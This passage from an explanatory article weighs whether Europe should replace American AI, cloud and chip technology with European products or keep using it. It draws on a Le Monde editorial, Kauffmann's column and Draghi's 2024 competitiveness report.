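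The newspaper rejected the idea that Europe could avoid trouble by keeping quiet. The EU had accepted one-sided tariffs to escape a confrontation with Trump, and his administration had answered with new threats. "Complacency does not buy peace, it sustains blackmail," the newspaper wrote. It argued that continuing to depend entirely on foreign technology would make Europe a vassal, and that AI made this dependence more serious because it also shapes culture and ethical choices.

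Le Monde considered it unrealistic for Europe to make everything itself. It supported the Commission's plan to concentrate investment on a few critical areas: semiconductors, AI, data storage and processing, and the security of digital infrastructure. It acknowledged that European products would probably cost more at first and might perform less well. American companies can draw on more efficient capital markets and Chinese ones on state subsidies, while European investment remains scattered and often too small. National governments also have wide latitude in applying the laws, and each might put its own interests first.

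### Should Europe replace American technology or use it?

The opposing case starts from these admissions and holds that Europe gains more by adopting American technology than by replacing it. Most of the benefit of a general technology goes to the businesses and public services that use it well, wherever it was invented. A German machine builder or a Spanish hospital that adopts the best available AI today may gain more than one that waits for a European product, and the money saved can go to industries where Europe is already strong. Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness supports part of this argument. It concluded that it was too late for Europe to build broad challengers to the largest American cloud companies, though it still recommended European suppliers for sensitive uses.

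Adoption also addresses a weakness in the case for sovereignty. A European product that is worse and more expensive makes its users less competitive, and a poorer Europe has less to spend on chips, research or defence. Protection can also produce suppliers that depend on public contracts and never catch up.

The two sides disagree most about the United States. Buying American makes sense if Washington would never use Europe's dependence against it, or if customers could change supplier within weeks. Kauffmann's column undermines the first assumption. An administration willing to threaten Denmark over Greenland might also interfere with a cloud contract, even if the company would rather keep the business. The second assumption holds only for some products. An office can replace a chatbot in an afternoon, but a tax authority may need years to move its records and rewrite its software.

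The argument for replacement is therefore strongest where an interruption would stop a government, a hospital or an army from working and no substitute is available. Elsewhere, the gains from using the best product will usually outweigh the risk. This division is compatible with Kauffmann's wish that citizens remain masters of their tools, since she has not called for Europe to stop buying American technology. But European governments would have to agree on which systems are critical and then pay more for them, and she says they take this kind of joint decision too slowly.
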